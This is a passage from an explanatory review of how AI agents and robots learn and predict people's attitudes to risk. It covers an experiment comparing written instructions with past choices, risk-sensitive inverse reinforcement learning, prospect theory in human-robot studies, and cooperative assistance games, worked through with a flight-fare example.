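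*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) directly compared instructions with choices. Its 267 subjects, all adults in the United States, first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. With those choices still on the screen, they then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. Finally, they chose from 13 new, similar pairs themselves. The researchers built two agents on the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. One received the subject's first 13 choices and the other received the prompt. Either agent's decisions could determine a subject's bonus, so subjects had a reason to write the prompt carefully.

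The agent given a person's past choices correctly predicted 74% of their new choices, and the agent given written instructions predicted 71%. The difference is statistically clear but small, less than half a choice in 13. An agent with no information about the person scored 65%, so the past choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. The match rate counts every error equally, whether the options were nearly tied or the mistake was serious, so it doesn't show how much either agent's errors would matter to the person.

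Two choices were enough to match the prompts, if they came from the harder pairs or from those designed to reveal Allais-type behaviour. Two easy choices, in which one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average, raised the score only to 68%. This suggests that a booking agent should ask about two fares that the user would find hard to choose between.

The prompts fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude wrote a prompt from each subject's 13 choices, an agent using it scored 73%, which was not statistically different from the score of the agent that saw the choices. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the subjects' prompts. The subjects wrote much more often about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning it, while Claude wrote more about "expected" and "value". The advantage depends on which model writes the prompts.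 In a repeat of the analysis with GPT-5.4, GPT did no better with prompts it wrote itself than with those people wrote, but it scored 74% with Claude's prompts.

Results also varied widely between people, which the average doesn't show. Past choices worked better for 46% of subjects, prompts worked better for 28%, and the two methods tied for the rest. Ellis and Huang counted how often each subject showed an Allais-type reversal of preference. The two methods worked about equally well for subjects with no reversals. Each additional reversal, up to four, was associated with a drop in performance of 4.1 percentage points for the agent using prompts and 2.6 for the agent using past choices. One plausible explanation is that people whose preferences don't fit a simple formula can still act on them but have trouble putting them into words.

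Users are poor judges of which method suits them. Leaving out ties, 56% handed their decisions to the agent that did better for them, which is not significantly different from chance. Most chose the agent they believed to be at least as good as the other, but those beliefs were often wrong.

An agent that has both a user's prompt and a record of the user's choices must decide which to follow when they conflict. When one Claude agent had only the prompt and another had only the choices, the two disagreed in 25% of cases. Given both in those cases, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own conflicts. Unless a developer decides which should count for more, the choice of model will affect the outcome.

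These results show that lottery choices predict similar lottery choices. The new pairs closely resembled the old ones, and subjects answered both in one session, with real money at stake. The experiment did not test whether lottery choices also predict which flight someone will book, so it does not contradict the advice against using them. An agent booking flights should therefore ask about fares, at realistic prices.

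### Learning from demonstrations

People also reveal their attitude to risk by driving, trading or steering a robot. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such behaviour to the costs or rewards that would explain it. Most early versions assumed that people minimise expected cost. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, dropped that assumption. They supposed instead that a person evaluates an uncertain cost Z as

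ρ(Z) = maximum over q in P of E_q[Z]

where P is a set of probability distributions that the person guards against, which they call the risk envelope. A risk-neutral person's envelope contains only the true distribution, and the most cautious person's contains every distribution. CVaR and many other measures have this form. It is the same calculation as maxmin, so the envelope can represent dislike of risk, dislike of ambiguity, or both.

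In the fare example, the envelope is a range of probabilities that the meeting will move. An agent can narrow that range by watching the traveller shop, as follows.

1. It starts with every chance from 0 to 1.
2. The traveller buys Fare B when a changeable ticket costs $400. If the envelope included any chance above 0.3, B's worst expected cost would be more than $400, and the traveller would have bought the other ticket. The agent discards everything above 0.3.
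3. On another trip the traveller buys B when the changeable ticket costs $375, so the agent discards everything above 0.25.
4. When the changeable ticket costs $345, the traveller buys that. The envelope must therefore reach at least 0.19, and its upper end is between 0.19 and 0.25.

Braking and steering come in degrees, so Singh and colleagues use calculus for this step. Their algorithm finds the distributions under which no small change in the person's action would have lowered the expected cost. It then discards every distribution under which the action's expected cost is higher than the maximum among those it found. If the person acts optimally and the researchers know the costs, the remaining set always contains the true envelope, so early estimates err on the side of caution. Singh and colleagues prove that predictions eventually become exact, but only with strictly convex costs and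 unlimited optimal demonstrations from across the full range of situations.

The researchers tested a version of the method on ten people in a driving simulator. Each person followed an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the car ahead held its course, sped up or slowed down, with a probability of 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with a probability of 0.1. The drivers knew the possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. Because the drivers planned several moves ahead and the researchers did not know the drivers' costs, this version estimated the costs and the envelope together by statistical fitting, without the guarantee.

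After a minute of training data, the risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral one for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22%. The gain was largest for a driver who stayed about six car lengths back, and small for a risk-neutral driver who stayed about three back. This was an early demonstration that the approach could work, but testing ten people for one minute each provides only weak evidence about drivers in general.

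Many demonstrations teach the agent nothing because they rule out only what earlier ones already had. Chen and colleagues let the learner choose the situations. Before each step, it estimates which part of the envelope's boundary each possible situation would test, and it favours situations least like those it has already used. This made learning faster and less erratic in simulations. They also tried it in a small driving demonstration, where the learner controlled the car in front. A car on a real road should not brake just to see how the driver behind reacts, but a booking agent can choose its questions this way without harm. If it knows that the certainty equivalent for B is between $350 and $450, it can ask about a changeable fare at $400 and then, depending on the answer, at $375 or $425, which narrows the range to $25.

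Chen and colleagues assume that the person's envelope stays fixed, and acknowledge that people adjust their view of the odds as they gain experience.

### One choice, several explanations

The most cautious driver in the simulator acted as if the car ahead would slow down with a probability between 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. This driver may have known the rough odds and wanted a wide margin of safety, or may have believed that the other car braked all the time, and the range would be the same in both cases.

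Clatterbuck and colleagues give an everyday example in which two diners, Kate and Tate, book the same mediocre restaurant. Kate books it because she is cautious, while Tate doesn't mind risk but dislikes the food at the fashionable restaurant. If the fashionable restaurant started taking reservations, Kate would switch and Tate wouldn't, so an assistant that had learned only what they booked couldn't tell which restaurant to book for each of them.

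Suppose a traveller buys Fare A and would have paid up to $425 for it. Expected utility with constant absolute risk aversion explains this if the coefficient a is about 0.003. Buchak's rule explains it with linear utility and r(0.8) = 0.65. A risk-neutral traveller who thinks the meeting has a 35% chance of moving would also pay up to $425. Two further choices can distinguish these explanations.

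| Choice | Curved utility | Extra weight on bad outcomes | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original fares | A | A | A |
| All prices at a tenth of the original | B | A | A |
| The original fares, once the traveller accepts that the chance is 0.2 | A | A | B |

Real people may combine all three, and some unrecorded reason, such as an employer's rule, could produce the same purchases. Better prediction doesn't show which explanation is right either. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, a standard expected-utility model fitted to each subject's choices predicted 75% of the new choices, and cumulative prospect theory did about as well, although the two theories explain the choices differently.

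An agent that only books similar fares at similar odds doesn't need to know whether a user's choices reflect caution or a mistaken estimate of the odds. The distinction matters when the stakes change or when the agent knows the odds better than the user does. If a traveller overestimates the chance of having to move a trip, the agent should tell them the correct figure. If it mistakes the error for caution and copies it, the traveller will keep paying for protection they don't want.

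### Biases the user would disown

When a user's choices rest on wrong odds, the agent should correct for them, since nobody wants it to preserve a factual error. Other habits are harder to classify as errors or preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish stated preferences, which the user reports, revealed preferences, which best explain what the user does, and deep preferences, which would best serve the user's own values. They regard deep preferences as the ideal but the hardest to learn, and suggest that developers protect these preferences with fixed limits.

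Some choices don't reveal a risk attitude that the agent could copy. A traveller might buy ticket A when the website describes B's terms for changing the date as a "$500 penalty", but buy B when it describes the same terms as a "$150 saving". That traveller has no settled preference between the two. In other cases the user has a risk attitude they would defend, as someone who makes Allais's choices might. A developer who treated every departure from minimizing expected cost as a bias would give everyone a risk-neutral agent.

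The user is the best judge of whether a preference of theirs is a bias, provided they can see what it leads to. An agent could tell a frequent traveller that always buying A will cost, on average, about $2,500 more over 50 trips than always buying B, and that always buying B will probably lead to around ten bills of $750. Both facts matter, since either alone would push the traveller towards one option. If the traveller still wants A, the agent should buy A.

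It is less clear what to do when someone approves of B in advance and then balks when it is time to buy. They may be giving in to a passing fear, or they may have learned how much they mind the risk now that the money is real. Ellis and Huang note that people's choices may differ from what they say because of present bias or a wish to give respectable answers, among other reasons, and that their true preference may then be unclear. When the user bears the cost, the agent should normally give more weight to the choice made with real money, unless the user asked it beforehand to hold them to the plan.

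### A procedure and its warning signs

For an assistant that makes repeated choices for one person, the following steps use the better evidence without asking much of the user.

1. Ask one 0–10 question about the kind of decision at hand, and use the answer to choose a coarse class.
2. Offer two realistic choices that are close to a toss-up for that class, preferably as part of a real purchase, and state the odds.
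3. Draft a short description of the user's attitude from the answers, including the kinds of decision it covers, and let the user correct it. This makes use of the finding that a model can write better instructions than most people can, and leaves the user in charge of them.
4. Update the description from later purchases, but only where the agent knows which other options the user saw.
5. Before the agent handles much larger sums or a new kind of decision, ask again.

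The developer should also put a sample of users through the procedure twice, a couple of weeks apart. If the two sets of results have a correlation well below 0.8, the agent should stay close to its default settings. For a single user, these signs suggest that the agent has learned the wrong thing:

| Warning sign | Possible cause | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Answers change with the wording or order of the options | No settled preference, or confusion | Keep the default and ask at the next real purchase |
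| Instructions and past choices point to different fares | Poor wording, or past choices that someone else restricted | Show the user a case where they conflict |
| The user always buys the flexible fare, at any price | An employer's policy, or an exaggerated idea of the odds | Ask who pays and how likely a change seems |
| The fitted setting would refuse a modest coin flip at any prize | A rule that fits small purchases only | Check with a question about larger stakes |
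| A cautious traveller's agent also becomes cautious about restaurants | An instruction applied too widely | Limit the instruction to travel |

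## Predicting what a partner will do under risk

An agent may know how much risk a traveller wants to take and still wrongly predict which fare they would buy on their own. People misread prices, act from habit and exaggerate small dangers. The agent would correct these errors when booking for the traveller, but it has to account for them when predicting what the traveller will do, such as whether they will cancel the agent's booking and make their own.

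### The noisily rational model

The most common model in robotics assumes that people usually choose the best action but make random mistakes. If R(a) is the expected reward of action a, the probability that a person takes it is

P(a) = e^(θR(a)) / Σ e^(θR(b))

where the sum covers every available action b, including a. The rationality coefficient θ sets the amount of noise. At θ = 0 the person chooses at random, and as θ grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. Many papers call this the Boltzmann model.

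In the fare example, Fare B costs $50 less than Fare A on average. With θ = 0.02 per dollar, the model predicts that the traveller buys B 73% of the time, and with θ = 0.1 it predicts 99%. A post by the Stanford AI Lab identifies the model's main weakness as its inability to rank a worse action as the most likely one. Even if the traveller buys A on most trips, no value of θ makes the model predict A more than 50% of the time.

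However, the weakness depends on how one defines the reward. If R measured how good each fare is for a cautious traveller, instead of its average cost, the same formula could easily predict A.

Researchers still build on this model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) suggests treating a person as acting from habit with some probability and as noisily rational otherwise. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) applies the formula separately to a demonstrator's choice of strategy and to their errors in carrying it out, so a robot need not infer a bad plan when a person fumbles a cup.

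### Cumulative prospect theory

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory, published in 1992, adjusts both the rewards and the probabilities before averaging. It assumes that people judge each outcome as a gain or loss, x, from a reference point, such as the price they expected to pay. The subjective value of x is

v(x) = x^α for a gain, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for a loss

When α and β are below 1, each further dollar gained or lost matters less. Here λ measures loss aversion, and a value above 1 makes losses count for more than equal gains. A probability p of a gain gets the weight

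w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and losses use the same formula with δ in place of γ. Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026), in *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, give the 1992 values as α = β = 0.88, λ = 2.25, γ = 0.61 and δ = 0.69. With these, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, a 20% chance as 26% and an 80% chance as only 61%.

If there are several possible gains, the weight on the best one is w of its probability. The weight on each smaller gain is the amount by which w rises when that gain's probability is added to the total probability of the better gains. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst.

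The prediction can depend heavily on the reference point. Suppose the traveller counts every dollar spent as a loss. With the 1992 values, Fare B is then as bad as paying $372 for certain, which is less than Fare A's $400, so the theory predicts that the traveller buys B. But if the traveller expected to pay $400, Fare A is neither a gain nor a loss, while B offers a likely gain of $150 and a possible loss of $350. The theory then gives B a value below zero and predicts that the traveller buys A. An agent using the theory therefore has to guess what price the traveller had in mind, which may depend on something as minor as which fare came up first in the search.

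### Drivers at a yellow light

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared how well a robot could predict people with each of the two models. Their "risk-aware" model replaces R(a) in the noisily rational formula with the value from cumulative prospect theory.

In their first study, 30 people in the United States answered online questions about approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late, which also carried a fine. The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions left out the odds, some stated them as a percentage, and some gave a record, such as 19 red lights for the last 380 cars that accelerated. The researchers asked the questions both with and without an eight-second time limit.

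Most people chose to stop in every version. When the chance of a red light was 95%, stopping also had the higher expected value, and the two models fitted the answers about equally well. When it was 5%, accelerating had the higher expected value, and the risk-aware model fitted much better by exaggerating both the chance of a red light and how bad it would be to run it. In control questions where one option was far better on average, people chose that option 93% of the time, so they were not answering at random.

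The 1992 values can account for some of this caution without fitting. They give a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 11%, so the theory predicts that people will stop if the fine for lateness is below about $41. Someone minimising expected cost would stop only if the fine were below $25. A real driver would also have good reason to stop for fear of a crash, which neither figure includes.

The researchers' motivating example is a self-driving car waiting to turn left across the path of a driver who may run the light. They suggest that a risk-aware car would predict this and wait. In the 5% condition, though, the better, risk-aware model would make the car more likely to turn, because it predicts that the driver will probably stop. The noisily rational model puts the chance that the driver accelerates at one half or more, which favors waiting. A car that turned whenever the driver was more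 likely to stop would sometimes turn in front of one who kept going. It needs to consider both the remaining chance that the driver accelerates and how bad a collision would be.

### Stacking cups with a robot

In the second task, a person and a robot arm stacked five cups into a tower. A stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. An unstable one took less work and earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time and then earned nothing.

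Fifty people answered online after watching five videos of each kind of tower. The stable tower stayed up in all five of its videos, and the unstable tower in one. The Stanford AI Lab reports that 84% of people in its preliminary studies preferred the stable tower.

Ten members of the Stanford community then worked with the robot itself. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with the robot using the noisily rational model and one with it using the risk-aware model, in varying order. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational model predicted the unstable tower, so the robot using it often reached for the cup that its partner wanted and then had to change its plan.

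People finished faster with the risk-aware robot, and its arm travelled a shorter distance. Kwon and colleagues treat the shorter distance as a sign of safety, because the arm moved further when it got in someone's way. Participants also felt they worked more efficiently with this robot. They tended to prefer it overall and to rate it as more enjoyable and better at understanding them, but these three results fell just short of statistical significance.

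This is reasonable evidence that a robot helps more when it correctly predicts its partner's choice. It is much weaker evidence for prospect theory, because a robot that only counted earlier choices would also have predicted that the partner would choose the stable tower.

### Did the theory predict the right tower?

The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average and the stable one 20, so even a slight dislike of risk would make people choose the stable tower. Yet with the 1992 values, cumulative prospect theory favours the unstable one:

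- *Unstable tower:* w(0.2) × 105^0.88 = 0.261 × 60.1, or about 15.7
- *Stable tower:* 20^0.88, or about 14.0

Each additional point adds less value, which makes the unstable tower less attractive, but the extra weight on its 20% chance more than offsets this. Predicting the stable tower would require lowering α to about 0.81, raising γ to about 0.85, or changing both by smaller amounts. The risk-aware model predicted correctly only after the researchers had fitted it to people's choices.

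The risk-aware model's fit is not impressive, because the models only had to match one number in the online study, the share of people who chose the stable tower. The risk-aware model has six parameters, three of which matter when there are no losses, so it can match almost any share. The researchers also scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them. The noisily rational model scored about as well as a coin toss, which is the best it can do when most people choose the option with the lower average payoff.

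The significance tests add little. The test for the online study has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 parameter sets the researchers sampled, not the 50 people who answered. It therefore seems to show that repeated fits gave similar results, but it provides little evidence about whether another 50 people would choose the same way.

The study did not test a simpler explanation. If people value points at R^α, any α below about 0.97 makes the stable tower the better choice, with no change to the probabilities. A noisily rational model with that one extra parameter would also have predicted the stable tower.

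Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overfit when data are scarce, and an extra experiment in their appendix addresses this problem better than their main studies do. Seventeen people played two maze games with a two-minute limit on each. They could see the rewards along each route, but there was a 5% chance that they were really in a second maze with different rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each player's moves in one game and used them to predict the same player's moves in the other. The risk-aware model predicted those moves better. The experiment tests the models on data they were not fitted to, and it covers a sequence of moves, whereas the main studies covered only single decisions.

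### Described odds and experienced odds

The 1992 values, which picked the wrong tower, do predict the two choices that the researchers report from the test maze.

| Choice | How people learned the odds | Higher average | Prediction with 1992 values | What most people chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points for sure, or a 20% chance of 105 | Watching or building towers | The gamble | The gamble | 20 for sure |
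| 2 points for sure, or a 5% chance of 25 | Written description | 2 for sure | The gamble | The gamble (12 of 17) |
| At least 0.9 for sure, or 1.6 with a 5% chance of losing 10 | Written description | The riskier option | The safer option | The safer option (15 of 17) |

A possible reason is that people treat rare events differently depending on how they learned about them, which researchers call the description-experience gap. People who read the odds once tend to give rare events too much weight, as prospect theory predicts, while people who learn the odds from repeated experience tend to give rare events too little. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes this finding in people as a comparison for language models, and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) starts from the same difference.

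The unstable tower resembles what *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (2025) calls a "rare treasure", an option that usually gives a poor result but occasionally gives a very good one. In the experiments it cites, people tried such options too rarely.

For the towers, experience would only have needed to remove the extra weight on the unstable tower's 20% chance of success. Without that extra weight, the theory values the unstable tower at about 12.0, below the stable tower's 14.0. Bad luck during practice could also have contributed, since someone who builds the unstable tower five times has about a one in three chance of seeing it fall every time. But luck can't explain the online answers, because online participants saw exactly one success in five videos.

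This is still a guess, because the towers and mazes differed in many other ways and a 20% chance is not very rare. A direct test would be to give one group the tower's odds in writing and let another group learn them by building towers.

An agent should record how its partner learned the odds. A traveller who has just read that one in five meetings gets moved may overestimate the risk of Fare B, while one who has visited the same client many times may underestimate it.

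Recent events also make a partner's choices harder to predict. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* describes a "wavy" pattern in people's repeated choices. After a rare event, people first act as if it had become less likely, most strongly about three trials later. Their sensitivity to it then rises, peaking 12 to 15 trials after the event. A traveller who has just paid $750 might therefore keep buying B for a few trips and switch to A much later. However, trips weeks apart may not follow a pattern found in quick laboratory trials.

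### Whether caution is a mistake

Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower the "suboptimal" choice. It earns one point less on average, but it avoids an 80% chance of getting nothing. People told to earn as many points as possible have some reason to prefer the unstable tower, though even over ten towers, always building it would beat the 200 points from stable ones only about 62% of the time. People who chose the stable tower are better described as "cautious", unless they misjudged the odds.

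*Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) draws on a theory that people who seem irrational may be acting rationally given their own limits and their own understanding of the task. Whether a partner is irrational or rational in this sense would matter if a robot tried to talk its partner out of building the stable tower, but it doesn't matter if the robot only has to avoid reaching for the same cup.

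A small study by Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, shows how easily researchers can mistake a sensible choice for a bias. Ten people held a robot's handle and had half a second to reach a target. The robot either helped or pushed sideways, and a screen showed the chance of a push, from 10% to 90%. Before each reach, people could relax or make the effort to brace against a push.

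Five people braced at almost every probability, and the other five braced more often as a push became more likely. The researchers describe the first group as strongly risk averse. But in their model, with success worth 1 and failure worth −1, bracing raises the average result whenever twice the chance of a push exceeds the cost of the effort. The fitted cost for everyone in the first group was 0.01, the lowest value allowed. At that cost, someone with no aversion to risk would also brace every time, even when the chance of a push was only 10%. One participant said they cared only about succeeding and didn't mind the extra effort.

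The second group braced on fewer than 10% of reaches when the chance of a push was 10%. The researchers interpret this as people underestimating a small risk. However, these participants had fitted effort costs above 1.1, and at that level a person who knew the exact odds would not brace at all.

An ordinary logistic curve with two parameters also matched the choices about as well as the four-parameter prospect theory model. The fitted weighting parameters changed a lot when the fitting started from different values, so a robot should not treat them as facts about its partner.

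### Longer tasks and partners who respond

Much of a partner's behaviour is a response to what the agent does. Çelikok and colleagues model a person who watches a machine propose each action and can override it with some effort. The person assumes the machine will do what they want from the next step onwards, so they override it only if their own best action is better than the proposed one by enough to justify the effort. Suppose the agent has booked Fare B for a traveller who finds it as bad as paying $420. Fare A would be $20 better, so the traveller will cancel and rebook only if they find the trouble less bad than paying $20.

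In one example, someone asks a car to take them to a vegan restaurant but knows there is a doughnut shop on the way. The person would take control near the shop and stop for a doughnut. A car that predicts this can take a route that avoids the shop but is two steps longer, which the person may accept because overriding the car also takes effort. So far the researchers have tested the idea only on simulated people.

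When each side tries to predict the other, the agent also needs to limit how far it reasons. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) extends prospect theory to such tasks. It assumes that a person expects their partner to reason one level below them and makes a noisy best response to the behavior they predict. Someone at the lowest level follows a simple fixed policy, which ends the chain of predictions.

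Most recent tests of prospect theory in this field use simulated partners programmed to follow the theory. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) found that an agent coordinated better with such a partner when it inferred the partner's sensitivity to risk than when it assumed the partner was rational. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a similar advantage when a robot learns what simulated users want. These results show that an agent does worse with the wrong model when people behave as the theory assumes, but they can't show how often people behave that way.

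Waldner and colleagues simulated competition in seven simple two-player games. Some players maximised expected reward, as a typical learning agent does, and others stood in for people by following prospect theory with its 1992 parameter values. In one game designed to cause trouble for prospect theory, the theory's adjustments changed nearly half of the choices under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. But changes in behaviour did not reliably change the rewards. The simulated people who learned as they played did poorly in a game about coordinating on one of two outcomes, but the learning agents had no clear advantage over them in Chicken or a penny-matching game. An agent that can predict its partner's biases therefore won't always gain much from doing so.

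Developers can also train a model on human choices instead of picking a formula. The data for *Centaur* (2024), a general model of human behaviour in experiments, include 1,015,249 choices from experience by 3,942 people, who sampled two lotteries as often as they liked before choosing one for real. A developer of a cup-stacking robot will have far less data about cup stacking, and a model trained on lotteries may not transfer to that task.

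With so little data, a developer would do well to start by counting how often people in the same situation have taken each action. The developer should replace that count with the noisily rational model or prospect theory only if the new model predicts held-out choices better, preferably at odds and stakes that were not used to fit it.

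## Planning together while the partner's aims and risk attitude are uncertain

An agent that can predict its partner's next move may still not know what the partner is trying to achieve. A partner who realises this can act partly to inform the agent, for instance by booking one trip by hand to show it which kind of ticket they like. The agent then has to plan for what it might learn from the partner's actions, and the partner has to consider what the agent will conclude from them.

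### A game with shared rewards

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game between a person and a robot.

1. Chance fixes the starting state and a parameter θ, which describes what the person wants. The person sees θ. The robot knows only how likely each value is.
2. At each step, both see the current state and each takes an action.
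3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.
4. The state changes, and they play the next step.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if alone. The robot also must not adopt the rewards it infers as its own. If it learns that people want coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for them, not want some itself. In the game, the robot's fixed aim is to do well according to the person's rewards, whatever they turn out to be. It therefore benefits from learning about θ, and the person benefits from revealing it, although neither has been instructed to teach or learn.

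Finding the best pair of strategies seems very hard because the two players have different information and each must allow for the other. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simplify the problem by imagining a coordinator who knows only what both players know. The coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule, such as "if you prefer staples, make staples". Because θ is the only thing the person knows that the robot doesn't, this turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process, a problem for one planner who can't see part of the state and works with probabilities for it. The robot can then choose its action using only the current state and its belief about θ, without remembering the history that led to them.

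Questions fit into such a plan like any other action. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same game to assistants built on language models, which ask a question when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking.

### Why an expert should not always act like one

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ can be anything from 0 to 1. The person first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

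Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who considered only their own two items would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then infer that the person much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. They should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while someone who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly one half.

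The researchers also simulated people steering a robot around a map with several rewarding areas. A demonstrator who acted as an expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. More instructive routes gave the robot a better estimate of the rewards, and they did better on every measure across 500 randomly chosen sets of rewards. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to behave in ways that look inefficient.

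### Robots that miss the lesson

A robot that doesn't expect a person to teach it can become impossible to correct. In an example from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

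A literal robot assumes that the person picks at random among the moves that suit their goal. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place a block at the side, while someone who wants the tall one is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If the robot initially gives the wide shape probability b, a block at the side raises that to 2b/(1 + b). When b is 0.2, the new probability is only a third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. It does the same if the person starts with a block on top, so a person who wants the wide shape can't get it whenever b is below a third.

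A pragmatic robot assumes that the person is trying to be understood. If the person puts a block at the side, the robot concludes that they want the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall shape would have put the block on top, where it could only mean the tall shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for fully rational players, one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint plan if each goal has its own signal and signalling leaves the person no worse off.

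However, people don't always teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that a pragmatic robot with a person who isn't teaching never does better than a literal robot with a person who is. In their tests on demonstrations from 60 people, the literal robot did slightly better even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. One likely reason is that people vary in how much they teach.

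Suppose 20% of people in the blocks example want the wide shape. The literal robot fails all of them. If nobody teaches, the pragmatic robot builds the wide shape for everyone who wants it, but also for half of those who want the tall one, so it fails 40% of people. It does better than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach. But people can avoid the pragmatic robot's mistake by learning to place the top block first, while they can't avoid the literal robot's. That probably justifies some early failures in a robot that someone uses every day, but probably not in one that each person uses only once.

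### Larger tasks

Exact planning over beliefs soon becomes impractical. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents an approximate method that works on a much larger task, in which an assistant helps someone build a house in the game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. A standard learning method mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated person, its assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158.

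Real players rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for one trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others. Its performance depended heavily on the simulated person used in training. The best simulated person combined planning with imitation of real players, because those that only planned built far faster than people do. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models the same way but did not try it.

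A shared goal also doesn't guarantee that two learners will coordinate. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play repeatedly and must work out what each other's actions mean. With the paper's algorithms, the pair earns, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The researchers prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share, unless two classes of computing problem that most researchers believe to be different are the same. This limit applies to guarantees for the hardest cases, and pairs may do much better on ordinary tasks.

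### Two attitudes to risk

All these planners maximise an average, both over what may happen and over what the person may want. Capponi and colleagues allow for other attitudes to both kinds of uncertainty. In their version, θ is the person's type, which includes their attitude to risk and how they trade off different costs, such as time and tolls. The person judges the total cost C by their own risk measure, ρ_θ. The machine doesn't know the type, so any plan gives it a range of possible scores, one for each type. It combines them using a risk measure of its own, ρ_M, and minimises

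ρ_M(ρ_θ(C))

The inner measure covers uncertainty about the world, such as traffic, and the outer one covers uncertainty about the person the machine is serving. If both are plain averages, the game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with costs in place of rewards.

In the fare example, suppose there are two types of traveller. One minimises mean cost. The other weights the mean and the CVaR over the worst 20% of cases equally, so finds Fare B as bad as paying $550 (0.5 × $350 + 0.5 × $750).

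| Type of traveller | Fare A | Fare B | Loss from the wrong fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimises mean cost | $400 | $350 | $50 if the agent books A |
| Gives CVaR half the weight | $400 | $550 | $150 if the agent books B |

If the probability of the cautious type is p, booking A loses $50 × (1 − p) on average and booking B loses $150 × p. These losses are equal at p = 1/4, so an agent that averages over types should book A when p is higher. An agent that considers only the worst-served type compares $400 with $550 and books A whenever p is above zero.

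Between these extremes, the agent can apply CVaR to the types themselves. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) does this for robots that learn from demonstrations, by balancing the average result against the CVaR over the reward functions that the person might have. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to tasks with continuous movements, as an alternative to planning for the worst reward function. For the fares, the choice matters a great deal:

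| How the agent combines the two types | Books A when the chance of the cautious type is above |
|---|---|
| Average | 25% |
| Half average, half CVaR over the worst-served 20% | about 8% |
| CVaR over the worst-served 20% | 5% |
| Worst case | 0% |

This caution costs the other travellers money. If one traveller in a thousand is cautious, the worst-case agent loses its users $49.95 each on average, while always booking B would lose them 15 cents. For a choice of fare, going by the average seems right unless the wrong ticket would ruin someone. But the average counts a dollar lost by either type of traveller equally, which a developer may not want if the cautious travellers are also poorer.

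### Learning the type along the way

After each action by the person, the machine updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If π(θ) is its current probability for a type and σ(a | θ) is the chance that this type takes action a in the present situation, the new probability is

π′(θ) = π(θ)σ(a | θ) / Σ π(θ̃)σ(a | θ̃)

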